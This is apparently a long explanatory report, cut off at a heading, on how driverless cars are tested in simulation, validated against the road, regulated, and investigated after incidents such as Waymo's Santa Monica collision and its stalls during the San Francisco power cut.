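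The annotators flagged any plausible risk, and no car drove the planned paths, so these percentages are not crash rates. The labels were also most consistent among the project's own researchers. Still, the results are a good reason not to measure safety by closeness to a human path.

### Scenes that nobody recorded

A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what a car's sensors will detect next. It compresses recent sensor data into a set of numbers, predicts how they will change given the car's steering and braking, and converts the prediction back into images. Each prediction becomes part of the input for the next, so the scene can respond to the driving software. A single network can therefore replace the scene, the sensor model and the other road users.

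Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model in February, basing it on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. Google DeepMind trained Genie 3 on a very large and varied collection of videos, and Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data (distances measured with laser pulses). Engineers can change how the car drives, rearrange the road and traffic, or describe the scene they want in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

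Waymo claims that its world model can produce situations its fleet has never encountered, and that scenes remain realistic when the car leaves the recorded route. Methods that only reconstruct a recording fail there because the recording has no view from the new position. A world model fills in the missing view with a plausible guess. If a parked van hid a driveway in the recording, the model has to generate the driveway, and the test result may depend on whether it also generates a car coming out.

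Waymo's announcement gives examples but no measurement of realism, and no crash or failure rates for the driving software in these scenes. The lidar data for rare events are particularly uncertain. A network can learn what a flood looks like from videos, but videos contain no laser measurements. Calm water can reflect a laser pulse away from the car, so nothing returns to the sensor. Unless Waymo had enough lidar recordings of floods, the model's output for this effect is a guess. An elephant is probably easier to simulate, because its shape largely determines the lidar measurements.

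Engineers who simulate a flood must also choose the road and decide what counts as a failure. Two months after the announcement, a Waymo car detected water on a 40 mph road and drove on at reduced speed. A simulated flood would have exposed that fault only if the engineers had tested a fast road and counted driving on as a failure.

Wayve, a British company, has also built a world model, called GAIA-2. It generates camera video in which engineers can control the other road users. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) covers dozens of such models, including GAIA-2. A common weakness is drift, in which small errors build up from one prediction to the next. A kerb that moves 5 cm in the same direction every simulated second will be a metre out of place after 20 seconds.

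Two research models address drift differently. Epona predicts the scene's motion separately from its fine visual detail. Orbis represents the scene with continuous numbers instead of a fixed set of codes, which proved more stable over long periods.

Zeng and Dong warn that better-looking video doesn't necessarily lead to safer driving. They also list hallucination, in which a model invents things, as a continuing problem. Objects that disappear matter just as much in a safety test. To reproduce the crash of 8 May, a world model would have to keep the police officer in the scene while traffic hid them from view.

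Generated scenes, like those found by adversarial searches, have no known frequency on real roads, so results from a thousand simulated tornadoes can't contribute to a crash rate without an estimate of how often cars encounter tornadoes.

### Checking a simulator against the road

#### Paired runs

Engineers can run the same scenario on a track and in simulation, then compare when the car brakes and how much room it leaves. They need many runs of each, because a simulator can get the average right and the variation wrong. Here is an invented example:

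| Gap left after stopping | Track | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 4.0 m | 4.1 m |
| Typical variation (standard deviation) | 1.0 m | 0.5 m |
| Chance of no gap, and so a collision, if gaps follow a bell curve | 1 in 32,000 | Less than 1 in a quadrillion |

The averages differ by only 10 cm, but the simulated car would practically never crash. With ten runs of each, it would be hard to tell the difference in variation from chance. Real gaps may not follow a bell curve so far from the average, which is another reason to be careful with crash rates based on a few track tests.

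Two errors can also cancel out. Suppose the simulated car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, while the real one manages only 5, but the simulated car starts braking a quarter of a second later than the real one. At 34 mph, both cars stop in the same place. At 67 mph, the real car travels 7.5 metres further than the simulated one. A company that checked this simulator only on city streets would get over-optimistic results on freeways.

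Testing the sensor model and the brakes separately would have revealed both errors. The EU's approval rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), let manufacturers validate individual models, the whole system or both. The rules suggest comparing detection rates, positions and speeds over time, and the moment braking starts.

#### Matching traffic

For traffic as a whole, engineers compare the distributions of speeds, gaps and near misses in simulation with those in recordings of real traffic. Near misses are especially useful because they resemble crashes but are common enough to count. The comparison has to use data that wasn't used to tune the simulator. For the Michigan team's simulated drivers, that would mean crashes from another state or period.

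#### Predictions made in advance

A company can't tune its simulator to match data that don't exist yet, so predictions made before the cars drive can test it. Suppose the simulator predicts 50 hard-braking events in the first 100,000 miles in a new city, and the cars then record 80. Chance typically changes such a count by only about 7, so the simulator is almost certainly wrong about something in that city.

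The same method works poorly for rare events. If the simulator predicts 0.05 crashes over that distance and none happen, the prediction looks right. But if the true rate were ten times higher, there would still be a 61% chance of no crashes.

### Why floods and roadworks are harder to check

Most of the data used to check simulators against the road come from ordinary driving, so errors in rare events have little effect on the overall agreement rate. If 10 of 1,000 comparison scenes involve roadworks and the simulator is wrong in all 10 but right in the rest, it still agrees with the road in 99% of scenes.

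Checking rare scenes separately leaves very few comparisons. If a simulator gives the right result for all ten floods in a company's records, the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence still allows an error rate of up to 26% on floods. After 1,000 correct results in ordinary scenes, it allows up to 0.3%.

A flood also changes several parts of the simulation at once. Water affects the sensors and covers kerbs and lane markings. Other drivers may stop, turn round or use the wrong side of the road. A physics model based on dry and wet tracks doesn't cover deep water, which can lift the car until its tyres lose their grip. Good results for each part on ordinary roads are therefore weak evidence that the simulation matches a flood.

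Roadworks are easier to stage, because a company can put cones on a track, but their layouts vary widely. The planners that Ghosh and colleagues tested had been trained on a million ordinary scenes, and they often failed to make the lane changes that the roadworks required. Even the best scored less than 60 out of 100. Simulated drivers based on ordinary traffic could have the same weakness, following the painted lanes where real drivers would follow the cones. The car being tested would then face unrealistic traffic.

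Because there are so few real cases for comparison, a simulated failure is often more informative than a simulated pass. Engineers can recreate a failure on a test track to check whether it also happens there, but a pass may only mean that the simulator left out what makes the situation difficult.

### What regulators ask for

The EU regulation requires evidence about the simulator as well as the car. Under the 2022 text, which has since changed, a manufacturer must produce a "simulation handbook" covering the simulator's assumptions, limits, data and validation results. The manufacturer must also estimate the uncertainty in the results and add a suitable safety margin. For example, if a simulator predicts stopping gaps to within a metre, a simulated gap of half a metre shouldn't count as a pass. The approval authority reviews the handbook and may run its own physical tests.

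The regulation sets no required level of accuracy, so the manufacturer proposes and justifies a tolerance. It also requires the validation scenarios to be sufficient to ensure that the simulator performs the same way in other scenarios. For events with almost no real data, a manufacturer can argue from physics that the simulator will do so, but can't demonstrate it by comparing simulated results with real ones.

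The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are UN Regulation No. 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. Manufacturers must present a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough within its ODD. Assessors will also check whether simulation and track tests reflect real conditions and reliably predict how the system behaves, according to The Star's *UN adopts new driverless rules* (2026).

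Japan's representative explained in March that these rules rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring after launch than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report reproduced with GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. London notes in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that the draft set no minimum level of realism. Simulation quality had to be proportionate to the risk, and manufacturers had to explain any differences between simulated and real results. London works for rFpro, which sells simulators and so benefits from demand for better ones. He suggests that the draft set no threshold because a simulator's accuracy depends on how its users configure it, which makes simulators hard to compare. ASAM, an industry group, is working on standard measures.

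GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a European Commission proposal that would let an assessor run confirmatory tests in simulation, provided the tests stay within what the simulator can do. The condition is sensible, but if a company's simulator can't represent deep water, the assessor has to request a physical flood test or do without one.

UN experts are also considering simulation as an alternative to physical tests in other vehicle rules. After a workshop in May 2026, they had not yet agreed on credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing*. A later GlobalAutoRegs update lists the same issues as outstanding.

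The United States took part in the UN work, and the forum prepared a parallel Global Technical Regulation that suits the American system, in which manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that once the forum establishes such a regulation, each country in the agreement is expected to start adopting some or all of it, or explain in writing why it can't. American companies would have to meet its simulation requirements only if NHTSA wrote them into US rules.

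Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, urged NHTSA to include independent assessment in any such rules. The group warned that without it, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". It also wants companies to report how many miles their systems drive. Regulators could then compare the crash rate predicted by a company's simulator with the rate on the road.

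## Reconstructing incidents from video and sensor records

Recordings of real incidents provide rare scenarios that simulation designers don't have to invent. Investigators use a recording to work out where everyone was, how fast they were moving and what the driving software did. They can then simulate the event with one thing changed, such as the driver or the software version. Companies also use this method, called counterfactual simulation, to argue that a human driver would have done worse.

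### What each recording shows

| Source | Usual holder | What it shows | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle's cameras and lidar | The operating company | The surroundings, with measured distances | Anything behind an obstacle, or how the software interpreted the data |
| The vehicle's decision logs | The operating company | Detected objects, predicted movements, the planned path and braking commands | Objects that the software never detected |
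| Fixed cameras | Schools, shops and cities | The scene from outside, often from before the vehicle arrived | The software's decisions, or fine detail far from the camera |
| Cameras on school buses | School districts | A car passing while the bus has its stop arm out | Why the car passed |
| Bystanders' phones | Whoever filmed | Odd behaviour that lasts long enough to film | Usually, how the incident began |

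Only a car's decision logs record what its software perceived and decided. In late 2025, a Waymo car in San Francisco ran over and killed a cat called KitKat. Video shows the cat under the stationary car for several seconds while a woman crouching beside the car tries to coax the cat out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). Critics said that a human driver would easily have noticed something was wrong. But the video can't show whether the software failed to detect the woman and the cat, or detected them and still calculated that it was safe to leave, and engineers would fix those two faults differently.

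Video and sensor records sometimes don't show a human mistake that helps explain an incident. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus in January 2026, then passed it after a remote assistance agent wrongly answered that the bus's signals weren't active.

Logs and video are most useful together. A log can't list a child whom the software never detected, but an investigator can find her in the camera footage and then look for the gap in the log. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, NHTSA asked for this kind of combined record. It wanted video from 30 seconds before contact, synchronised with the car's planned paths, its predictions of where other people would go, and everyone's speed, along with a short explanation of the software's decisions. Waymo's reply reproduces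 the request, but the public copy leaves every answer blank.

The company therefore holds the most informative evidence about its own failures and decides what outsiders see first. The 2023 dispute over Cruise's crash video centred on this problem. Genuine footage can also mislead, because cameras often make a night street look darker than it does to a person. Critics made this point about the footage of Uber's fatal crash in 2018.

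### From footage to speeds and positions

An investigator with several recordings starts by synchronising them. A school camera's clock may differ from a car's by minutes, so the investigator lines up the recordings on an event that appears in both, such as the impact. A second shared event shows whether one clock runs faster than the other. Even an error of a tenth of a second matters, because a car at 17 mph covers 76 cm in that time.

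Calibration then relates points in the image to points on the road. The investigator corrects for lens distortion and measures the positions of at least four marks at the site, such as the corners of a crosswalk. Four are enough if the road is flat. Precision falls quickly with distance from the camera. For a camera 4 metres above the road with a 90-degree view 1,920 pixels wide, one pixel covers about 9 cm along the road at 20 metres and 74 cm at 60 metres.

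#### A speed estimate with its error

With the camera calibrated, speed follows from distance and time:

speed = distance × frames per second / number of frames

If a camera records 30 frames a second and a car takes 40 frames to travel between two marks 10 metres apart, the car's speed is 10 × 30 / 40 = 7.5 metres a second, or 16.8 mph.

If the distance could be wrong by 30 cm, that is an error of 3%. The count could be wrong by about one frame, or 2.5%, because the car may pass a mark between two frames. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

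total error = √(3² + 2.5²) = 3.9%

The estimate is therefore 16.8 mph, give or take 0.7. A wrong frame rate would cause a larger error. If the camera actually recorded 25 frames a second, the car was going only 14.0 mph. Phones and security cameras often vary their frame rate, so investigators should use each frame's time stamp where one exists.

Speed at impact is much harder to measure, because a braking car slows down too quickly to be timed over a long interval. In the last tenth of a second before it hits something at 6 mph, a hard-braking car averages about 7 mph and moves 31 cm. If the measured positions at the start and end of that interval could each be wrong by 10 cm, the distance could be wrong by 14 cm, and the estimate becomes 7 mph give or take 3. A distant camera may clearly show that a car braked, but not how fast it was going when it hit someone. The car's own wheel-speed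 records are better evidence of impact speed, but the company owns them.

#### Re-running the event

The investigator can now rebuild the scene in simulation, including parked vehicles and anything else that blocked a view. Before changing anything, the investigator should replay the original event and check that the simulation reproduces it. If the simulated car stops short of a person whom the real car hit, the reconstruction is wrong.

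It makes sense only after that to substitute another driver, a newer version of the software or a lower speed. The result is a prediction about an event that never took place, so nobody can check it directly. Investigators can show how uncertain it is by repeating the run many times, varying the speeds and positions within the measurement errors. If the car hits the pedestrian in half those runs, a single run with no collision is weak evidence that the car would have avoided the pedestrian.

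The method can produce evidence against a company as well as for it. When a test driver took over from the software, Waymo simulated what would have happened otherwise to see whether the software would have hit anything. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) lists these simulated contacts alongside actual ones. In all three events, actual or simulated, in which a pedestrian or cyclist struck the Waymo car at low speed, the car had just slowed and stopped, perhaps in a way the other person didn't expect.

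### How Dash2Sim turns dashcam clips into tests

Ordinary drivers' dashcams cover far more places than any company's fleet. Dash2Sim automates most of the steps in turning a dashcam clip into a simulation, and Ghosh and colleagues used it to rebuild thousands of American roadworks scenes.

A single moving camera can't establish scale, since a film of a model street could look the same as a film of a real one. Most dashcam clips also lack GPS data, and where it exists it often puts the car in the next block. Dash2Sim uses Google Street View to solve both problems:

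1. It finds Street View panoramas from near the clip's location and matches fixed features across the panoramas and the dashcam frames.
2. From the way these features shift between images, it calculates where the camera was for each one. This technique is called structure from motion.
3. It scales and moves the whole reconstruction until the panoramas sit at their known positions, which gives the dashcam car a path in metres on a real map.
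4. It detects and tracks vehicles, people, cones and barriers in the video, and uses estimated depth to place them in three dimensions.
5. It adds a road map from OpenStreetMap and exports everything to the nuPlan simulator, where a planner takes over from the original driver for 15 seconds.

Dash2Sim recovered a scene from 4,244 of 4,375 clips. On test recordings with known positions, its scale was within 0.3% of the true one. That error would change a speed of 17 mph by only 0.05 mph, far less than the error in the fixed-camera example. This precision applies to the car carrying the camera, but Dash2Sim smooths the paths of other road users by assuming that they move at constant speed, which is unrealistic when someone brakes hard or runs into the road.

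In the tests, planners that used rules scored much higher than those that relied entirely on learned behaviour. The three fully learned planners scored between 17.7 and 32.7 out of 100, while one that follows hand-written rules scored 53.0 and one that combines learning with rules scored 57.5. Removing all the moving traffic raised the combined planner's score only to 62.2, so the layout of the roadworks caused most of the difficulty.

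Ghosh and colleagues also trained the weakest planner, PlanTF, on the new scenes. Before this training, it had hardly moved along its route. Training on scenes from a single city improved its performance across all 17 cities, and with scenes from every city it matched a better planner that hadn't trained on them. The clips are therefore useful training material, but the better planner had scored only 24, so PlanTF still couldn't cope with roadworks.

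Dash2Sim isn't ready for crash investigation. Its replay check works only if the original driver did nothing wrong, so a faithful reconstruction of a crash would fail it. Near misses also score badly, although Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that these are the events they most want to recover. To use crash videos, they would need a way to tell a real collision from one the reconstruction created by mistake.

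A dashcam also records only what is in front of the car, and the clips were filmed in daylight and good weather. The scenes have no traffic-light signals, and the simulated drivers don't obey people directing traffic. Dash2Sim therefore couldn't reproduce the crash of 8 May 2026, which began with a police officer's signal. No one yet knows whether a planner's score in these scenes predicts its performance on the road.

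### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica. The empty car then turned left from Pearl Street into 24th Street and drove north. Five vehicles were queuing at the stop sign in the opposite lane.

The NTSB used footage from a school surveillance camera and the Waymo car's cameras to reconstruct what followed. A nine-year-old girl got out of the fifth vehicle in the queue through its right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo car. She went towards the front of that vehicle and crossed the road quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car was coming from the front of the queue and had to pass the Suburban before reaching the gap, so the Suburban would have hidden her. The school's recording is especially valuable because the car's cameras probably couldn't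 show her getting out on the far side.

The car was travelling at 17 mph. It braked and hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries. She had come from the car's left, so she had almost crossed its path, and it might have missed her if it had arrived a fraction of a second later.

A Waymo remote assistance agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until police came. Santa Monica police said the girl had crossed outside an available crosswalk and away from the crossing guard on duty, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

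The first federal account, NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), opened the agency's investigation on 28 January and described the girl running from behind a double-parked SUV, but the NTSB later reported, based on video, that the SUV was in the queue for the stop sign. NHTSA also noted several double-parked vehicles, other children and a crossing guard nearby, all of which would have warned an approaching driver that children might step out.

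#### Waymo's comparison with a human

The wider public learned of the collision five days later from Waymo's blog, according to Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026). In the post, *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo said its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

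The NTSB's preliminary account confirms the 17 mph figure but gives no speed at impact. There is therefore no published independent check of Waymo's 6 mph impact speed or of its claim about when the software detected her.

Waymo's post doesn't name the model, but the description fits NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), which represents a sober driver who is already looking at the danger. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that researchers fitted the model's response times to those of human drivers who had their eyes on the road when a conflict arose. Once the modelled driver responds, braking increases steadily to a maximum, according to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey of such models. The modelled driver can also steer away.

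Waymo can make the benchmark stricter or more lenient by changing the response time, which is roughly like choosing a quicker or slower member of the public. A small change has a large effect at this range. The basic relation for a car that brakes steadily is:

impact speed² = starting speed² − 2 × deceleration × braking distance

A simplified estimate assumes that the car and the modelled human both brake at 8 metres per second squared from the moment they respond. The car then needs about 3.2 metres to slow from 17 mph to 6 mph, and the human needs about 1.2 metres to slow from 17 mph to 14 mph. The 2-metre difference takes about a quarter of a second to cover at 17 mph, so Waymo's claimed advantage amounts to starting to brake about a quarter of a second sooner.

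That is a plausible advantage for a machine. But the 14 mph would fall to about 12 if the modelled human responded a tenth of a second earlier, and rise to 16 if the response came a tenth of a second later. Waymo gave neither the response time it assumed nor an error range, so outsiders can't tell how much the figure depends on that assumption.

Much of the research on modelling attentive drivers comes from people with ties to Waymo. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), which presents another model of how people avoid crashes, had four Waymo employees among its contributors. Waymo also funded some of the research at Delft University of Technology. These ties don't make the models wrong, and peer reviewers can check a model in general, but without the inputs they can't check how Waymo applied it to this collision.

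The NIEON benchmark is harder to beat than the average driver, provided both start from the same position and speed. It assumes a driver who is never distracted, while real drivers outside a school may be looking at a phone or for a parking space.

#### Would a careful driver have been slower?

Waymo uses NIEON, its model of a human driver, for "responder-only" tests, which begin when someone else creates the danger. The model therefore covers how a driver would respond to the girl, but not how fast a driver would choose to approach a school at drop-off time. Waymo's phrase "in this same situation" suggests that the modelled driver also began at 17 mph.

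The starting speed matters more than the reaction time. The table below uses the same braking assumption as above, with the modelled human starting to brake 0.8 seconds after the girl appears. To match Waymo's figures under these assumptions, its car must have started braking a little over half a second after she appeared.

| Driver | Speed before braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo car | 17 mph | 6 mph (Waymo's figure) |
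| Modelled human | 17 mph | 14 mph (Waymo's figure) |
| Waymo car, slower approach | 15 mph | Stops in time |
| Modelled human, slower approach | 14 mph | 4 mph |
| Modelled human, slower still | 13 mph | Stops in time |

A human driver approaching at 14 mph would have hit the girl at a lower speed than the Waymo car did, despite reacting more slowly. The result for the Waymo car depends little on the assumptions. With steady braking from the same point, it would have stopped before reaching her from any speed below √(17² − 6²) = 15.9 mph.

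The car was well within the 25 mph limit where the collision happened, but it had left a 15 mph zone only about 40 feet earlier, roughly a second and a half before impact. It could have crossed the boundary at 15 mph and accelerated gently to 17, so the published figures don't show that it broke the lower limit. They do suggest that it wouldn't have hit her if it had kept to 15 mph for a few more seconds.

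Many drivers speed up when a lower limit ends, while others would stay slow beside a line of cars full of schoolchildren, and it is still unclear which a careful driver would have done. In *The feds are probing Waymo's behavior around school children*, Lee (2026) considered it unclear whether Waymo was at fault. Investigators could get useful evidence by measuring how fast human drivers pass the same queue on school mornings, and the school's camera may already have recorded some of them.

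Waymo's comparison is reasonable evidence that its car braked sooner than an attentive person would have, but not that such a person would have hit the girl. That depends on how fast the person would have been driving, which the model doesn't predict. Waymo combines the responder tests with other methods when it assesses its software, but its public statement about the Santa Monica collision relied on the responder test.

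#### The federal investigations

NHTSA is investigating how the car drove before it braked, as well as the braking itself. Its preliminary evaluation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system. The agency is examining whether the car used "appropriate caution" near the school, how the system should behave in and around school zones at drop-off time, whether it keeps to posted speed limits, and what the car did after the impact. It also asked Waymo how it maps school zones, how its software recognises groups of children, and what simulations it had run of the incident.

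Neither investigation has a published outcome. The Straits Times mentioned NHTSA's January probe in its 9 November 2026 report on the new school-bus query, but reported no finding. The NTSB issued its preliminary report on 3 March, and in early September its page on the collision still described every aspect as under investigation.

### Why filmed incidents can't give a failure rate

An incident becomes a public video only if it happens in front of a camera, someone notices it and someone shares it. The chance of each varies widely. Suppose Waymo cars illegally pass 100 school buses in each of two cities. If cameras on the buses record 90 of the passes in one city and bystanders film two in the other, the first city would appear to have 45 times as many illegal passes, although both had the same number.

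*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Los Angeles school district said it had no documented violations by driverless cars around its buses. The cars may have committed none, or nobody may have been in a position to record them.

People are also more likely to notice and share a driverless car's mistake than a human driver's. According to Blad, school-bus officials estimate from surveys that drivers in the United States illegally pass stopped buses 42 million times a year, and hardly any of these violations become news. The Waymo car in Austin was one of six vehicles that passed the same stopped bus. A collection of viral videos would therefore make driverless cars look worse than human drivers even if the driverless cars passed stopped buses less often.

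Bus cameras designed to catch violations also don't supply the number of successful encounters. Waymo told a local television station in January 2026 that its cars safely handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week and that it was confident they did better than human drivers. That statement doesn't establish a violation rate.

Footage can reveal failures that a company hasn't made public. Waymo itself reported the Santa Monica collision, which NHTSA then investigated, because its car had hit someone. NHTSA also investigated a Waymo car that drove around a school bus in Atlanta in September 2025 without hitting anyone, and it lists "Media Reports" as the reason for opening that investigation. Waymo's own monitoring may have caught the Atlanta failure too, but outsiders have no way of knowing.

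One authentic clip can establish that a type of failure happens, and a regulator can then demand the numbers needed to calculate its rate. After the Santa Monica incident, NHTSA asked Waymo to count related crashes, complaints from bystanders and citations from school districts over three years. It also asked how many times each car had driven through a school zone, which would provide the measure of exposure. The public copy omits the answers, so only NHTSA and Waymo can calculate the rate.

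## What a vehicle does when it meets an unfamiliar situation

A driverless car has nobody in the driver's seat to take over when it meets something its software can't handle confidently. The car can drive on more cautiously, stop, or ask a person elsewhere for advice. These three options depend on the software detecting that something is unusual. The company can also keep its cars away from places where trouble is likely.

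### Estimating that a scene is unfamiliar

Recognition software usually produces a score for each answer on a fixed list. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of an answer = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all answers

Suppose a network classifies the road surface as wet, dry or icy, and a deep flood produces scores of 6, 2 and 1. The softmax formula turns these scores into a 98% probability of "wet". The three probabilities must add up to 100%, so the network cannot assign any to "none of these", and it can give "wet" as high a probability for the flood as for a damp road.

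Engineers can try to detect unfamiliar scenes by training several networks separately and comparing their outputs, which tend to differ on scenes that were scarce in training. They can also compress each scene into a list of numbers and measure its distance from the nearest training examples, or check whether the camera and lidar data are consistent.

Each of these methods can miss an unfamiliar scene. Networks trained on the same recordings share the same gaps and may agree on a wrong answer. If water depth made no difference in the training data, a puddle and a flood may produce almost the same numbers. Adding sensors may not help either. Glen Chou of Georgia Tech said in WSB-TV's *Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue* (2026) that water can scatter laser light and cars generally lack the equipment to measure a puddle's depth precisely.

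A familiar scene can also be dangerous because of what happened a moment earlier. Before the crash of 8 May 2026, traffic hid the police officer, and the intersection then looked clear. A detector that used only the current view would probably have classified it as ordinary.

Making the detector more sensitive produces false alarms. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of those scenes and 1% of ordinary ones. In a million scenes, it flags 95 unfamiliar ones and about 10,000 ordinary ones, so fewer than 1% of its warnings are correct. A car that stopped or asked for help at every warning would make little progress, but with a stricter threshold the detector would miss more unfamiliar scenes.

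### Driving on with more caution

A car usually drives on when its software detects a hazard but calculates that the car can get past. It slows down, leaves more room and reassesses the hazard as the view improves. This works well if the main danger is a collision, because a car that slows from 40 to 20 mph needs a quarter of the braking distance to stop.

Slowing down doesn't stop a car from floating. A 2.2-tonne car with an underside of 8 square metres gets about 800 kg of lift from every 10 cm of water above its underside, so it would float before the water reached 30 cm above that level. A car that slows down but keeps going can therefore drive further into a hazard that it can't back out of.

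### Stopping

A car should stop if the software can't find an acceptable path, if an important part fails, or if it needs advice and can't get any. It looks for a place out of traffic, signals, pulls in and stops. If it can't reach one, it may have to stop in its lane with its hazard lights on. The minimal risk condition is the stopped or otherwise stable state that the system tries to reach when it can't continue safely.

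The term "minimal risk condition" sounds more reassuring than it should. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith says he has pushed for four years to add a minimum requirement to the concept in SAE J3016, the industry standard that defines levels of automation. A level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself, while a level 3 system can rely on a person to take over. Smith writes that a car is arguably only level 3 if it pauses in a live lane to wait for help in a way a human driver wouldn't.

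A stopped car can endanger people nowhere near it. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Many cars can also stop at once. In April 2026, at least a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu halted in traffic in one city, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

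### Asking for remote assistance

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote agents don't watch the cars continuously. The software sends an agent a specific question and decides whether to use the answer. Because the software has to start the exchange, it won't request help when it has misjudged a situation with high confidence.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars. About half worked in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines. Only the US-based Event Response Team, which handles crashes and other incidents, could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla's operators can go beyond remote assistance and drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

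A message between a Waymo car and a remote agent typically takes 150 milliseconds each way if the agent is in the United States and 250 if the agent is abroad. At 25 mph, a car travels 5.6 metres in the half-second a message takes to reach an overseas agent and return, and the agent also needs time to understand the scene. Remote assistance is therefore too slow to help when a child runs into the road, but it suits a car that has already stopped or can safely do so.

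*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, treats these delays as a serious risk. It cites research finding that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. For a stationary car, a quarter-second delay matters much less than waiting several minutes for an available agent.

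All seven companies that Markey questioned said their software would ignore dangerous advice from agents. But a car requests help because its own estimate is uncertain, so it may have little to check the answer against. In Austin, for example, a Waymo car accepted an agent's wrong answer about a school bus. None of the seven companies would disclose how often its cars request help, so outsiders can't calculate how large a surge in requests the agents could handle.

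### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, though, the software sent a request to a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and the car waited at the intersection for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks early in its deployment, out of caution.

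Waymo (2026) told the state's utilities commission that its cars had no notable problems for several hours after the first lights went dark around noon. At about 3 p.m., it began returning cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level and the answers slowed down. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its taxi service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back. One of its managers later told city supervisors that it had delayed the suspension partly because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

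Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The county's transportation authority described over 1,500 stalled robotaxis (SFCTA, 2026), but that is the number of stops, not cars.

Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. That is only about four crossings for each long stop, though some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA reports that at least three cars hindered emergency services and that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. An emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's hotline for first responders.

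#### Why the requests piled up

The number of agents needed depends on how often cars ask and how long each answer takes:

people busy at once = requests per minute × minutes per answer

Suppose 1,000 cars each request help from a person every three minutes, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. That makes about 333 requests a minute, each occupying one person for half a minute, so about 167 people are busy at any time.

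Seventy people could answer only 140 requests a minute. Each car drives for two and a half minutes between requests, so they could keep only 350 cars moving. Of the 650 stationary cars, 70 would be getting an answer and 580 would be waiting for one. The queue would stop growing at that point, because a waiting car doesn't send another request.

| How often each car asks, if answers are immediate | People needed | Cars stationary with 70 people | Average wait for a free person |
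|---|---|---|---|
| Every 10 minutes | 50 | 50 | Almost none |
| Every 6 minutes | 83 | 230 | 1.1 minutes |
| Every 3 minutes | 167 | 650 | 4.1 minutes |

These request rates are invented, and Waymo's 70 agents have to serve every city, but the table shows how suddenly a queue can form. With 70 agents, cars wait very little if each requests help every ten minutes, but they wait a long time if each requests it every three. This may be why Waymo's service kept up for hours and then deteriorated quickly.

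Waymo's staffing could have been more than enough for a normal day. If 3,000 cars each request help once every 50 minutes, for unrelated reasons, about 30 people are busy on average. That number typically varies by about 5.5 (√30), so 70 people would practically never all be busy. The calculation fails when a power cut causes hundreds of cars to request help for the same reason. Koopman called the outage an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

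The order in which agents answer the cars also matters. Smith noticed in pictures of the outage that some robotaxis were blocking others. If the car at the front of a line asks for help last, answering the cars behind it first won't get any of them moving. Smith suggests that poor management of the queue may have added to the delays caused by the shortage of agents.

#### What Waymo changed

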